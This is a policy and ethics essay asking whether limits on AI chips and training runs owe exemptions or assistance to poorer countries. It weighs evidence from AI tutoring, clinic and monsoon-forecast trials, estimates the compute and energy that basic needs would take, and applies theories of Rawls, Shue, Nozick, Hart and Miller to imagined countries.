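The second premise is that some people cannot subsist without the resource and cannot afford a substitute. Kerosene meets a need directly, by lighting a room or heating a meal. Computing power helps only indirectly with health, schooling or food, because a nurse, teacher or farmer still has to act on a model's answer. Norwegians had good schools and hospitals in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so people in at least some countries can live decently without AI.

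But Norway has plenty of doctors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. A country that cannot afford enough doctors for decades might be able to afford an AI system that did part of their work. Sahebi and Formosa judge AI by what people are able to do and be. They take this approach from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who stress that people differ in how much well-being they can get from the same resource. If AI works in Kano, it could be a necessity there even if it is only a convenience in Oslo.

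#### AI tutors in schools

The best result from a poor country's schools is in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers worked with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, and randomly chose half the classes to use Google's Gemini model. For eight weeks, those pupils spent half their mathematics lessons working in pairs with Gemini, while their teachers set the topics and led discussions. An outside firm wrote the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

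The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a frontier model rather than from using computers at all. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, but an argument from basic need is mainly about those who were behind. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of earlier attainment, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 (0.258 − 0.195).

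Trials in American schools have produced smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of the AI tutor on Khan Academy, an online learning site, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as when pupils use Khan Academy without the AI. Pupils asked the tutor for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In another American programme, pupils were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

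Older students have done better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors built AI tools for their own classes. *StudentBench* (2026) found AI tutors as effective as human ones at preparing people for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. People who take the GRE usually want to study, and they can read well.

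In schools, supervision may matter more than the AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal found large learning gains in India when staff helped schools use Khan Academy properly (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). If ordinary learning software and a good supervisor can achieve that much, pupils have a substitute for frontier AI, and the second premise is doubtful for schools.

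#### AI in clinics

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI system that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The system was safe and cost $0.04 per patient, but the trial did not show that it made patients healthier. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

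The officers with AI did write better notes, and an earlier study of the same group of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, good notes can be misleading. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A physician examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

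The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the number of illnesses found. The health workers followed about a third of the advice and were hardly better than chance at picking out the useful part. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved only a little.

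Both trials took place in the first half of 2025, and models released since then may do better. But these trials do not prove that Kenyan or Nigerian patients need AI to reach a minimum level of health care.

#### Monsoon forecasts

Weather forecasting gives the argument its best support. Indian farmers who sow at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly messages giving the chance that lasting rain would begin in their area (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*). The forecasts combined two AI weather models with historical rainfall records and correctly predicted an unusual pause in that year's monsoon.

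The researchers compared their forecasts with what a farmer could work out from past seasons and from seeing whether the rain had started. Their forecasts for the following week were about 15% more accurate by a standard measure. At longer range, the AI models alone were not reliably better than the farmer's own reasoning, and only the combination of the two was.

Phone surveys in two states found that 31% to 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025), but the surveys had no comparison group. In the state of Odisha, the nonprofit PxD compared farmers who got voice calls and texts with farmers who got only texts (*Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*). This comparison can measure the effect of adding calls, but not the value of having a forecast.

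A 2022 trial in 250 villages in Telangana provides better evidence, though it used a seasonal forecast from a German climate institute instead of these AI models. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that farmers who learned the monsoon would arrive later than they had expected planted 22% less land, and those who learned it would arrive earlier planted 21% more. Families with the forecast ate 7% more per person. Digital Watch's *AI forecasts help millions of Indian farmers* repeats a claim that good forecasts can nearly double a farmer's income, far more than this trial supports.

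Food is a subsistence need by any definition, so farmers have a strong claim to forecasts. But producing those forecasts doesn't take many chips. Digital Watch reports that one of the two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM, can run on a laptop. One forecast also serves everyone in a district.

### How much computing power basic needs would take

Suppose that a country of 50 million people wanted every inhabitant to be able to send a good model ten requests a day. Assume that a request and its answer together take up 3,000 tokens and that the model uses 35 billion parameters for each token. (Many large models use only part of their parameters at a time.) Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The country's daily use is then

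50 million × 10 × 3,000 × 2 × 35 billion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 20% of its full speed, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so about 6,100 of them would be enough if people sent requests evenly through the day and night. If use at the busiest time is three times the average, the country needs about 18,400. At the World Bank's prices these would cost $550 million to $740 million, or $11 to $15 per inhabitant, before buildings and staff.

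Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If all 18,400 ran at full power day and night, they would use 226 million kWh a year, or 4.5 kWh per person. That is a little less than it takes to charge a phone every day for a year. Generating that electricity from gas would add about 1.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per person each year, less than burning a litre of kerosene does.

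Measured speeds suggest that the number of chips is about right. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports tests of a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. Under a heavy and steady load, a server with eight H100s could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. At these speeds, the country would need about 3,800 H100s on average if each of its requests contained 2,000 tokens and each answer 1,000.

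The energy figure is also plausible. Without the spare chips for busy hours, a request would use about 0.4 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT request, and Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* quotes an average of 0.34 from OpenAI's chief executive.

The result changes in proportion to each assumption.

| Assumption | H100s on average | H100s at a threefold peak | kWh per person a year |
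|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6,100 | 18,400 | 4.5 |
| Chips reach only 10% of full speed, as Epoch AI assumes | 12,300 | 36,900 | 9 |
| A small model using 3.5 billion parameters per token | 610 | 1,840 | 0.5 |
| One request a day instead of ten | 610 | 1,840 | 0.5 |
| An AI agent that processes a million tokens a day for each person | 205,000 | 614,000 | 151 |

Ten requests a day is far more than pupils sent in the Sierra Leone trial. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, so each of the 871 pupils sent roughly 65 in nine weeks, or about one a day. The last row of the table, which is closer to how programmers and office workers in rich countries use AI agents, would take as many chips as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Very long requests also use a lot of energy. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* reports Epoch AI's range for them as 2.5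 to 40 watt-hours each, so ten a day would use between 9 and 146 kWh a year.

#### Comparing the estimate with the limits

The 18,400 chips are about 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes as many operations as all the country's requests over two years and seven months. The electricity is less than 0.5% of the 1,000 kWh that the Energy for Growth Hub proposes as a minimum.

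The quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, about 50,000 H100s over three years, would have covered the basic needs of this country nearly three times over. But every middle-tier country had the same quota, so a populous one could have fallen short. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would need about 530,000 chips to meet the same standard. If the quota had lasted, it would have restricted basic needs there as well as luxuries, unless Indians could rely on foreign companies' data centres.

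Countries under an American arms embargo had no quota. Under the rule of November 2026, a data centre can rent only about 758 H100s to their companies before its suppliers need a licence. By the estimate above, that many chips could serve about two million people. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of these countries, has more than 100 million.

### Scarcity, luxuries and the danger of a single training run

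The third premise is that total use must stay below a limit that nobody can safely raise, so one person's use leaves less for others. This is true of emissions but generally not of computing power. Factories can make more chips, and the world's stock has more than tripled each year. A training cap does not create a shared total either. It applies to each run separately, so a run in Brazil leaves Kenya free to carry out one of the same size.

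The third premise would hold if the council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricted world chip production. Countries would then have to divide a fixed total, so a country that kept a million chips for advertising would leave fewer for clinics elsewhere. The governments that created this scarcity would owe poor countries the kind of protection Shue demanded in climate policy.

The fourth premise, that cuts in luxury uses would make enough room, holds for everyday use. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people. Giving each of them ten requests a day would take some 270,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the world's stock, and companies use far more than that to choose advertisements and videos. Individual requests are hard to sort into necessities and luxuries, since the same model helps with homework and writes jokes. A government could avoid this problem by guaranteeing each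 person a modest allowance of computing power without asking what it is for.

Emissions and computing power differ most in how they do harm. One household's kerosene lamp adds almost nothing to global warming, and exempting all poor households from an emissions limit would add only a little more. One frontier training run, by contrast, might be dangerous by itself. Suppose each run above a cap had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If 100 countries each did one such run, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. An exemption for poor countries could therefore defeat the purpose of a training cap, even if each country used it only once.

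Using a model to answer ordinary requests is much more like lighting a lamp than training a model is. A few people will ask for help with a cyberattack, but most pupils and farmers add nothing to the danger. The subsistence argument therefore applies far better to using models than to training them.

Unfortunately, a country that received enough chips for its people's basic needs would also have enough to break the agreement. Running at 40% of full speed, 18,400 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty, in about a day and a half, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over five months. Other countries could reasonably ask to inspect the chips, or offer to provide the same service from abroad, but they could not reasonably refuse both the chips and the service.

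Climate policy has another principle that people may want to apply to AI, called common but differentiated responsibilities. Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but those that emitted most in the past have to do more. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray 2022) proposes reviving it for AI's own effect on the climate. For the danger of frontier AI, the principle gives a good reason to put most of the burden on the United States and China, whose companies created it. But their past training runs did not use up something that belonged to everyone, as their emissions did with the atmosphere. The runs gave them an advantage but left other countries free to train models later.

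### Foreign services, downloaded models and electricity

Unlike kerosene, computing power can be used from another country. Someone in Malawi can get an answer from a data centre in Ireland in seconds, and the pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini, which Google runs on its own machines. The fifth premise, that the limit will deprive people unless they have special protection, is therefore false wherever a limit on chips leaves such services available. The premise is true of a model ban if nothing else can replace the model.

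Downloaded models are a second substitute, and no foreign government can withdraw them. A clinic that can do its work with one does not need the best closed model. The availability of such models is also the main objection to any subsistence claim to train a large model, because training would be necessary only if no existing model could meet the need, even with some adaptation.

Many people cannot use either substitute because they have no electricity or cannot afford a device. For the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa, the cheapest internet device costs about 99% of a month's income, according to the development blog Under Development. Under Development argues that people won't necessarily find the money for power lines and phones just because AI makes them more valuable, since electricity has been useful for 140 years and still hasn't reached about 600 million people in the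 region. It also points out that several obstacles often occur together, so removing one achieves little. For example, an AI system that detects breast cancer early saves few lives where patients cannot get chemotherapy.

AI can compete with people for electricity. The 26 megawatts that would serve 50 million people with AI could instead provide the 1,000 kWh minimum to 226,000. Most governments could defend using the power for AI, especially as the grid grew. A data centre with OpenAI's total capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, would use as much electricity as 16.6 million people at the minimum. If a poor country built one to train a frontier model while its villages had no electric light, the subsistence argument would count against the project.

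### Whether dependence is itself a form of insecurity

A defender of national computing power can reply that a foreign service is not a secure substitute. The workers in Shue's example, whose employer could cut off their food, were not free even while they had enough to eat. Likewise, a hospital that relies on a foreign AI service can lose it without warning, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Mozaffari and colleagues make a similar argument about weather and climate models. They want countries to be able to prioritize local dangers by training and adapting such models on their own machines.

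This repairs the argument only for services that people depend on. Judging by the evidence from Kenya, the clinics could have switched off their AI system without measurably affecting patients' health. That could change as the systems improve, or as staff forget how to manage without them. If a hospital had replaced its night doctor with an AI service, its patients would be in danger as soon as the service stopped.

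The risk of dependence also doesn't mean that every country must make what it needs. Many countries import all their vaccines. They need a reliable supply, for instance from several sellers, with a reserve in case all of them fail. For AI, a downloaded model running on a few hundred chips could keep AI available to clinics and schools during a ban. At the Kenyan trial's cost of $0.04 per patient, two AI-assisted consultations a year for each of 50 million people would cost about $4 million a year. So the risk of a cut-off is a good reason for a country to have some chips of its own for running models, but not for it to train frontier models.

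### A threshold that rises as others use AI

What people need also depends on the society around them. In 1776 the economist Adam Smith counted a linen shirt as a necessity because a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without one. People in a village that used only cash didn't need bank accounts, but someone without an account today may be unable to collect wages. If employers, schools and tax offices came to assume that everybody had AI, someone without it could lose work or public services, even if earlier generations had lived well without it.

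Most poor countries do not yet rely on AI in this way. Under Development reports that use of Anthropic's model Claude is 4.6 times what would be expected from population in Singapore, but only 0.2 times in Nigeria. In low-income countries, 57% of workers are in farming, where AI can so far do less of the work than in an office. The subsistence claim to computing power is therefore weaker today in Malawi than it would be in Singapore, and will grow stronger if Malawi's institutions start to rely on AI.

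A rising threshold could turn almost anything popular into a necessity. One way to prevent this is to ask whether people without AI lose access to work, care or government, not just whether they have less than others. A Kenyan software company that loses customers to a foreign rival with better AI has a complaint about fair trade, but its owners have no subsistence claim because they could still lead decent lives. If thousands of Kenyans lost their only income for the same reason, they would have a subsistence claim, though cash or other work might meet it better than chips.

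### Neglected languages and diseases

The best argument for training new models is that existing ones don't meet some needs. Under Development gives several examples. A system for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. General AI models from 2025 scored below 20% on West African cases of neglected diseases such as Buruli ulcer, which destroys skin and sometimes bone. When researchers tried a skin-disease app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis 17% of the time, although its developers had reported about 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients.

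Weather models have a similar weakness. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that developers usually train them to minimise total error. Rich regions have more weather stations, so training mostly corrects errors there. Even before AI, rich countries' temperature forecasts for seven days ahead were more accurate than poor countries' forecasts for the next day. One of the AI models in the Indian programme has improved forecasts most in wealthier, more densely populated places.

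Companies have little commercial reason to fix this, so a rule that stopped poor countries from fixing it themselves could deprive people of something they need. But the work takes much less computing power than frontier training. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave uninspected are enough to adapt a large model to Chichewa, and a model that recognises a few skin diseases would need far less computing power.

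Lack of data is a harder problem than lack of computing power. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5% kept patients' records digitally. More chips cannot make up for missing photographs of Buruli ulcer or missing weather stations. The subsistence argument therefore supports allowing small and medium-sized training runs and helping to collect data. It would support a larger run only if smaller ones had failed and the run was safe. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for medical technology, and a poor country could fairly ask for an exception on the same terms as a rich country.

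### Access to AI as a right

Some researchers would make access to AI a right without relying on the subsistence argument. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) observe that the European Union's AI Act gives nobody a right to use AI services. They want the law to guarantee present and future generations access to what AI systems produce. They argue that this output should be open to everyone, like books in a public library, because companies train models on writing and images that the public created. They also think that people without AI will fall behind at school and at work.

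Crowcroft and colleagues expect energy and networks to become so scarce that companies will ration access. They base this partly on a scenario in which 1.47 billion phone users each send 60 AI requests a second at busy times, or 88 billion a second in total. At ten requests a day each, the same people would send about 170,000 a second on average. Basic access would therefore be affordable even if heavy AI use strained power grids.

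If people earn access to AI by contributing to its training data, the argument from public knowledge gives English speakers a large claim and Chichewa speakers a very small one. The argument works better if knowledge belongs to everyone, whoever wrote it down. Even then, it supports cheap or open models but gives nobody a claim to the chips, which the public did not make. A civil right to AI would mainly bind a person's own government. Malawi could promise its citizens access, but it could not oblige a Californian company to provide it.

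A right to computing power as such would be no more convincing than a right to emit carbon dioxide, which Shue rejects. People need fuel only for what it does for them, and the same is true of chips. A better proposal would protect access to AI wherever it is the only affordable way to secure something to which people already have a right, such as basic health care or enough food. The subsistence argument then takes a narrower form:

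1. Everyone has a right to basic health care, schooling and food.
2. Some people can secure part of this only with an AI service, because they can afford nothing else that works as well.
3. A limit would take away the service, or the chips and small training runs on which it depends.
4. Exempting this use would add little danger.

Therefore whoever imposes the limit must exempt the use or provide an equally reliable substitute.

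The second premise is well supported for monsoon forecasts, plausible for some schools, and unproven for clinics. Small uses pose so little danger that a reasonable chance of helping patients or pupils should be enough to exempt them, even if one objects that a limit on dangerous technology should not have to allow for unproven benefits. Larger exemptions would need better evidence.

In this form the argument counts against cutting off a foreign hospital's AI service without notice and against refusing small orders of chips by default. It also counts against a ban on research that makes small models cheaper, unless the ban prevents a serious danger and poor countries receive something in return. If a Congolese clinic wanted sixteen H100s to run a downloaded model that helped its patients, and had no other secure way to run it, the argument would support allowing the purchase. It would not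 support allowing a frontier model to be trained in Kinshasa, because training it there would not make the patients healthier.

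## Where duties of assistance come from and how far they go

The subsistence argument protects people against a limit that would take away something they need. It does little for Malawi, which may already buy all the chips it can pay for. A duty to help such a country would need another source, such as its poverty, a loss that others have imposed on it, or a promise it has made. The source determines who has to help, how much they must give and when they may stop.

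### Rawls and burdened societies

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls works out which rules free societies could accept in dealing with each other. He calls a society well-ordered if it is liberal or at least "decent", meaning that it respects human rights, consults its people and does not attack its neighbours. Rawls argues that well-ordered societies have a duty to help "burdened" societies, which are peaceful but lack the political traditions, the skilled people and often the technology to become well-ordered.

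Poverty alone does not create this duty. Rawls believes that almost every country has enough resources to become well-ordered, and he attributes a country's prosperity mainly to its political culture. He points out that Japan did well with few natural resources, while Argentina had many and ran into serious difficulties. He also cites Amartya Sen's study of four famines in which a decent government could have prevented starvation despite any drop in food production. Rawls therefore thinks that money is often needed to change a society but is never enough, and that insisting on human rights, including women's rights, may help.

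This explanation only partly fits computing power. Better government would help Malawi run a steady power grid and attract investors. But a chip would still cost at least $30,000, and Malawian politics did not cause the concentration of the chip market.

Rawls's duty of assistance ends when a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still fairly poor. A country with working courts, schools and clinics could reach that point today without any AI. But if cyberattacks on tax records became so fast that only AI could detect them in time, a government without AI might be unable to govern, and helping it get AI would become part of the duty.

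Other philosophers agree that the duty ends once a target is met, but want a higher one. Tasioulas (2005), in *Global justice without end?*, objects that Rawls would let rich societies stop helping too early. Tasioulas would have them continue until the society they are helping respects everyone's right to an adequate standard of living, which is more than subsistence. *Duties to Burdened Societies*, a thesis from Durham University, accepts Rawls's view that people owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners, but argues that the duty to help poor countries develop is more demanding than its defenders assume.

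### Shue's three duties

Unlike Rawls, who focuses on a society's institutions, Henry Shue focuses on whether each person has the necessities. Shue argues in *Basic Rights* that every basic right brings three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right covers, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who still go without. He denies that rights divide into those that require only restraint and those that require help, since even a right not to be assaulted requires police, courts and the taxes that pay for them.

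The duty to protect requires governments to enforce the duty not to deprive and to design institutions that give nobody a strong incentive to break it. The American rule of November 2026 is badly designed in this respect, because it gives data centres good reason to turn away small customers such as a Congolese clinic.

Shue thinks people owe aid to those for whom they have a special responsibility, to victims of natural disasters, and to those who lack necessities because someone deprived them or failed to protect them. That last group includes many of the world's poor. Everyone can avoid depriving everyone else, but nobody can aid everyone, so institutions have to divide up the work of aiding people.

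According to Shue, people must be willing to give up anything except their own basic rights if others need it to secure theirs. Barry asks only for moderate sacrifices. But these duties cover only necessities, so a country whose people all have enough food, health care and security could not use Shue's argument to claim more chips.

### Compensation for people who bear the cost of a limit

Someone who denies any duty to help strangers could still accept that people who forbid others something should compensate them. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejects most redistribution of wealth, but he holds that people who ban a merely risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never cause an accident. Others may forbid him to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage,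 which could mean paying the extra cost of taxis.

Nozick limits this principle to activities that are an ordinary part of most people's lives but unusually dangerous when particular people do them. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with strangers therefore cannot claim compensation. The principle also covers only losses that put a person at a disadvantage compared with others.

Buying servers is an ordinary activity, so a Brazilian company that cannot get a licence because smugglers operate in Brazil is in much the same position as the driver. Training a frontier model may be more like Russian roulette, if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, and then nobody would have to pay a developer to stop. The same principle could therefore support compensation for chip controls but not for a training cap.

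The people whom a ban makes safer owe compensation to those it disadvantages, for as long as the disadvantage lasts. If a limit lowers the danger from AI, it makes almost everyone safer, including the people it disadvantages, so they can fairly expect others to compensate them for most of the disadvantage, but perhaps not all of it.

### Reciprocity for countries that agree to hold back

A country that agrees to a limit can appeal to fair play. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint project have a right to similar restraint from everyone who benefits from it.

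Nozick replies with a story about a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Residents take turns spending a day playing records and telling stories over it. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, because you never agreed to the scheme. This objection would help a state that stayed outside a training cap while others' restraint made it safer, but it would not help the United States or China once they had signed.

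Taken strictly, Hart's principle gives a country a right to equal restraint, not to money or chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, restraint would be equal only if the leading states either retired the large models they already have or shared them, much as the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. The claim would last as long as the country kept to the agreement.

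Rewarding restraint can also invite threats. Nozick compares a neighbour who wants to put up a building you would hate with one who announces such a plan only to sell you a promise to drop it. Paying the second neighbour gets you only what you would have had anyway. Governments could similarly announce frontier AI projects in the hope of being paid to cancel them. Offering a fixed package to every country that signs would give them less reason to do this than bargaining with each country separately.

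### Equality and national responsibility

Egalitarians think the gap between rich and poor countries is itself unjust, so they would not end assistance once poor countries reach a minimum. Rawls based his theory of justice within a country on an imaginary choice, the "original position", in which people agree on principles without knowing what place they will have in society. To find rules between countries, he repeated the exercise with representatives of whole societies. Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, considers starting instead with a single original position for the whole world. People who did not know whether they would be born in California or Malawi would probably choose rules that did more for Malawians.

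Charles Beitz proposed a principle of this kind for countries that trade with each other. It would allow inequalities between them only if the inequalities benefited the worst off. By that standard, the American lead in computing power would be acceptable only if it left the world's poorest people better off than a more even distribution would.

Rawls argues against a principle of equality between countries by imagining two well-ordered countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a quieter life. After some decades the industrial country is twice as rich, and the principle would require taxing it to support the other for as long as the gap remained. Rawls finds this unacceptable because both countries chose freely.

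The objection is a good one where countries chose their policy, but a country that tried to buy chips and could not get a licence did not choose to go without them. Children in the quieter country did not choose its policy either, although parents' decisions also affect children within every country.

The British political theorist David Miller gives national responsibility a larger role. In *Against Global Egalitarianism* (2005), he argues that nations could not govern themselves if everyone in the world had to have equal opportunities, because their different choices would keep producing inequalities that someone would then have to undo. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) summarises his further objections that equality would overburden the most productive countries and give others less reason to look after themselves. Miller still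 thinks everyone should have a minimum set of basic rights, which he derives from basic human needs.

Akhtar (2009), reviewing Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes how people who see a starving person tend to shift between seeing a victim and wondering what the person could have done to avoid it. People can shift in the same way when they consider a country that lacks chips. Its citizens have some responsibility for blackouts if they repeatedly elected governments that neglected the power grid, but much less if they live under a dictatorship. People in a country such as Malawi are not responsible for the price of Nvidia's chips.

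Barry and Valentini examined a group of objections to global equality, including Miller's and Rawls's, and concluded that these objections do not refute it, even together. But Barry and Valentini did not offer a full case for equality, so the dispute remains open.

Miller also gives egalitarians some support, because he thinks great inequality between countries is worrying mainly when it gives some of them power over others. A country might gain such power over its neighbours by having the only AI that can find the flaws in their banks' software, whereas being twice as rich does not by itself give it control. Someone who rejects equality of wealth can therefore still want to narrow the gap in AI, for instance by giving every country access to the defences that the strongest models make possible.

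Companies may have duties too, not just rich countries. Sahebi and Formosa list ten principles Martha Nussbaum has proposed for the world as a whole. One is that prosperous nations should give a substantial part of their national income to poorer ones. Another is that multinational companies should promote people's capabilities wherever they operate. This would apply to an AI company with customers or data workers in Kenya.

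### Three imagined countries

The following countries are invented, but each resembles some real ones.

- The **poor country** has 20 million people and an economy of $20 billion. Half its people have no electricity, and it has too few doctors, teachers and engineers to run its institutions properly. Anyone may sell it chips.
- The **refused country** has 50 million people, an average income of $9,000 and a stable democracy. Its companies have the money and electricity for 5,000 H100s, but the United States refuses a licence because smugglers operate there.
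- The **signing country** has a similar income and 100 million people. Its engineers might have trained a frontier model within ten years, but it joins a worldwide training cap and gives up the attempt.

| Ground | Poor country | Refused country | Signing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's duty of assistance | Help until its institutions work | Nothing, since its institutions already work | Nothing, for the same reason |
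| Shue's three duties | Aid until everyone has the necessities | Protection for services its people need, but nothing for lost business | Protection for services its people need |
| Compensation | Nothing, since nobody forbids it to buy chips | The extra cost of doing without its own chips | Nothing if it signed freely |
| Reciprocity | A small claim, if it signs as well | Nothing, since it made no agreement | Equal restraint from the leading states, or use of the models they keep |
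| Equality | The largest share | Some help to catch up | Some help to catch up |
| Miller's minimum | Help up to the minimum | Nothing, if all its people have the minimum | Nothing, if all its people have the minimum |

Rawls would still allow the refused country some grounds for complaint. He expects societies to agree on fair standards of trade and to correct cooperative arrangements that have unjustified effects on who gets what. The country could therefore ask for fairer licensing rules, though not for aid. As a well-ordered society, it might also owe help to the poor country.

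The compensation is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the companies rent 5,000 chips abroad, and each chip costs them a dollar an hour more than owning one would. They lose $43.8 million a year (5,000 × 8,760 hours × $1). If they had owned chips, they might also have made money by renting spare ones to customers in neighbouring countries. Full compensation would include that profit, but Nozick's principle might not, since it covers disadvantages rather than all losses.

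The loss to the signing country is much harder to estimate. If a frontier industry would have been worth $20 billion to it and had a 10% chance of succeeding, the lost opportunity was worth $2 billion, but if the chance was 1%, it was worth $200 million. No one could settle with evidence which probability is right. Reciprocity is a more practical basis for the country's claim to assistance, because the parties only have to check whether the leading states are restraining themselves or sharing their models.

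The signing country may also not have signed freely. If it joined mainly because members would not sell chips to outsiders, it consented only in a weak sense and could ask for compensation as well.

A poor country gives up very little by signing an agreement to cap computing power, since it could not have trained a frontier model. But by signing, it prevents foreign companies from building a data centre there that breaks the cap. The other members benefit from that, so the country can ask for something in return, such as money to pay inspectors and training for its own officials.

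#### Where the grounds conflict

A government with a limited budget might have to choose between compensating the refused country and helping the poor one, where the average income is one-ninth as high. The $43.8 million a year for compensation could instead connect about 158,000 people a year in the poor country to electricity, if a connection costs $278 per person, the average implied by an African estimate discussed below. Shue would put the electricity first, because people need it more than companies need cheap computing power.

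But the United States owes the debt because it refused the licence. Someone who breaks a shop window still owes the shopkeeper after giving the money to a hungry stranger. It would be fairer to raise the compensation separately from the aid budget. In countries where American cloud companies are exempt from the licence, a charge on their earnings there would raise the money from firms that gain from the refusal.

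The grounds for assistance also differ in what conditions donors may attach. Rawls would let donors make help conditional on respect for human rights, and deny it to aggressive regimes. A state that owes compensation has less right to attach conditions, just as a driver who hit your car cannot tell you how to spend the repair money. Compensation is difficult when a dictatorship's hospitals lose access to chips, because paying the government could strengthen it. Paying the hospitals directly, or a charity that supplies them, would respect the patients' claim without rewarding their rulers.

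Duties from different sources also end at different times. If the United States lifted its controls, it would owe the refused country no compensation for the period afterwards, but its duty to help the poor country would be just as strong.

### Whether help can make an unfair limit fair

Suppose the United States kept refusing the licence but paid the $43.8 million every year. Payment would spread the cost of the refusal among more people, which could make the refusal fair if the only problem was who bore that cost. The refusal would still need a good reason. Similarly, many countries let a government take a family's house to build a railway if it pays a fair price, but don't let it take the house for a minister's brother, whatever it pays.

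A limit on AI likewise has to be necessary and effective. Help for the countries that lose out can make the burden proportionate and divide it more fairly, but it cannot make the limit necessary or effective. Enough help could make a limit fair if its only faults were that the burden was disproportionate or unfairly divided. But if inspections of data centres would have stopped the smuggling just as well, the refusal would be unnecessary and therefore still wrong, even though the payment would make it less bad.

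Giving a country money also does not give it a vote. Rawls thinks rules between societies should require only what each society can accept without submitting to inferiority or domination. Help can even make domination worse if a country gives up its own chips in return for a foreign service that the donor can withdraw. A treaty that fixed the amount of help and let an outside body settle disputes would leave the country more secure than a yearly gift.

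Promised help may also arrive late or not at all. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year for climate policy by 2020, but according to the OECD they first provided that much in 2022. Nozick treats compensation as a condition of a ban, so people who do not pay have no right to forbid. Applying this rule to a training cap would be dangerous, because a late payment could free dozens of countries to start risky training runs. A safer rule would penalise the states that failed to pay, for example by suspending their use of old models trained above the cap until they paid.

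### Whether the help has to be AI

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* that helping poorer countries close the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, rather than charity. They would judge arrangements by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in technical standards, and whether countries build their own skills.

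Energy is one obstacle. The International Energy Agency estimates that giving everyone in Africa electricity by 2030 would require connecting 90 million people a year, at an annual cost of about $25 billion, or an average of $278 for each person connected.

Enough chips to give everyone in the poor country ten AI requests a day would cost about $220 million to $290 million. The same money would connect 800,000 to a million people to electricity, and power lines last much longer than chips. Half the population could not use the AI because they have no electricity.

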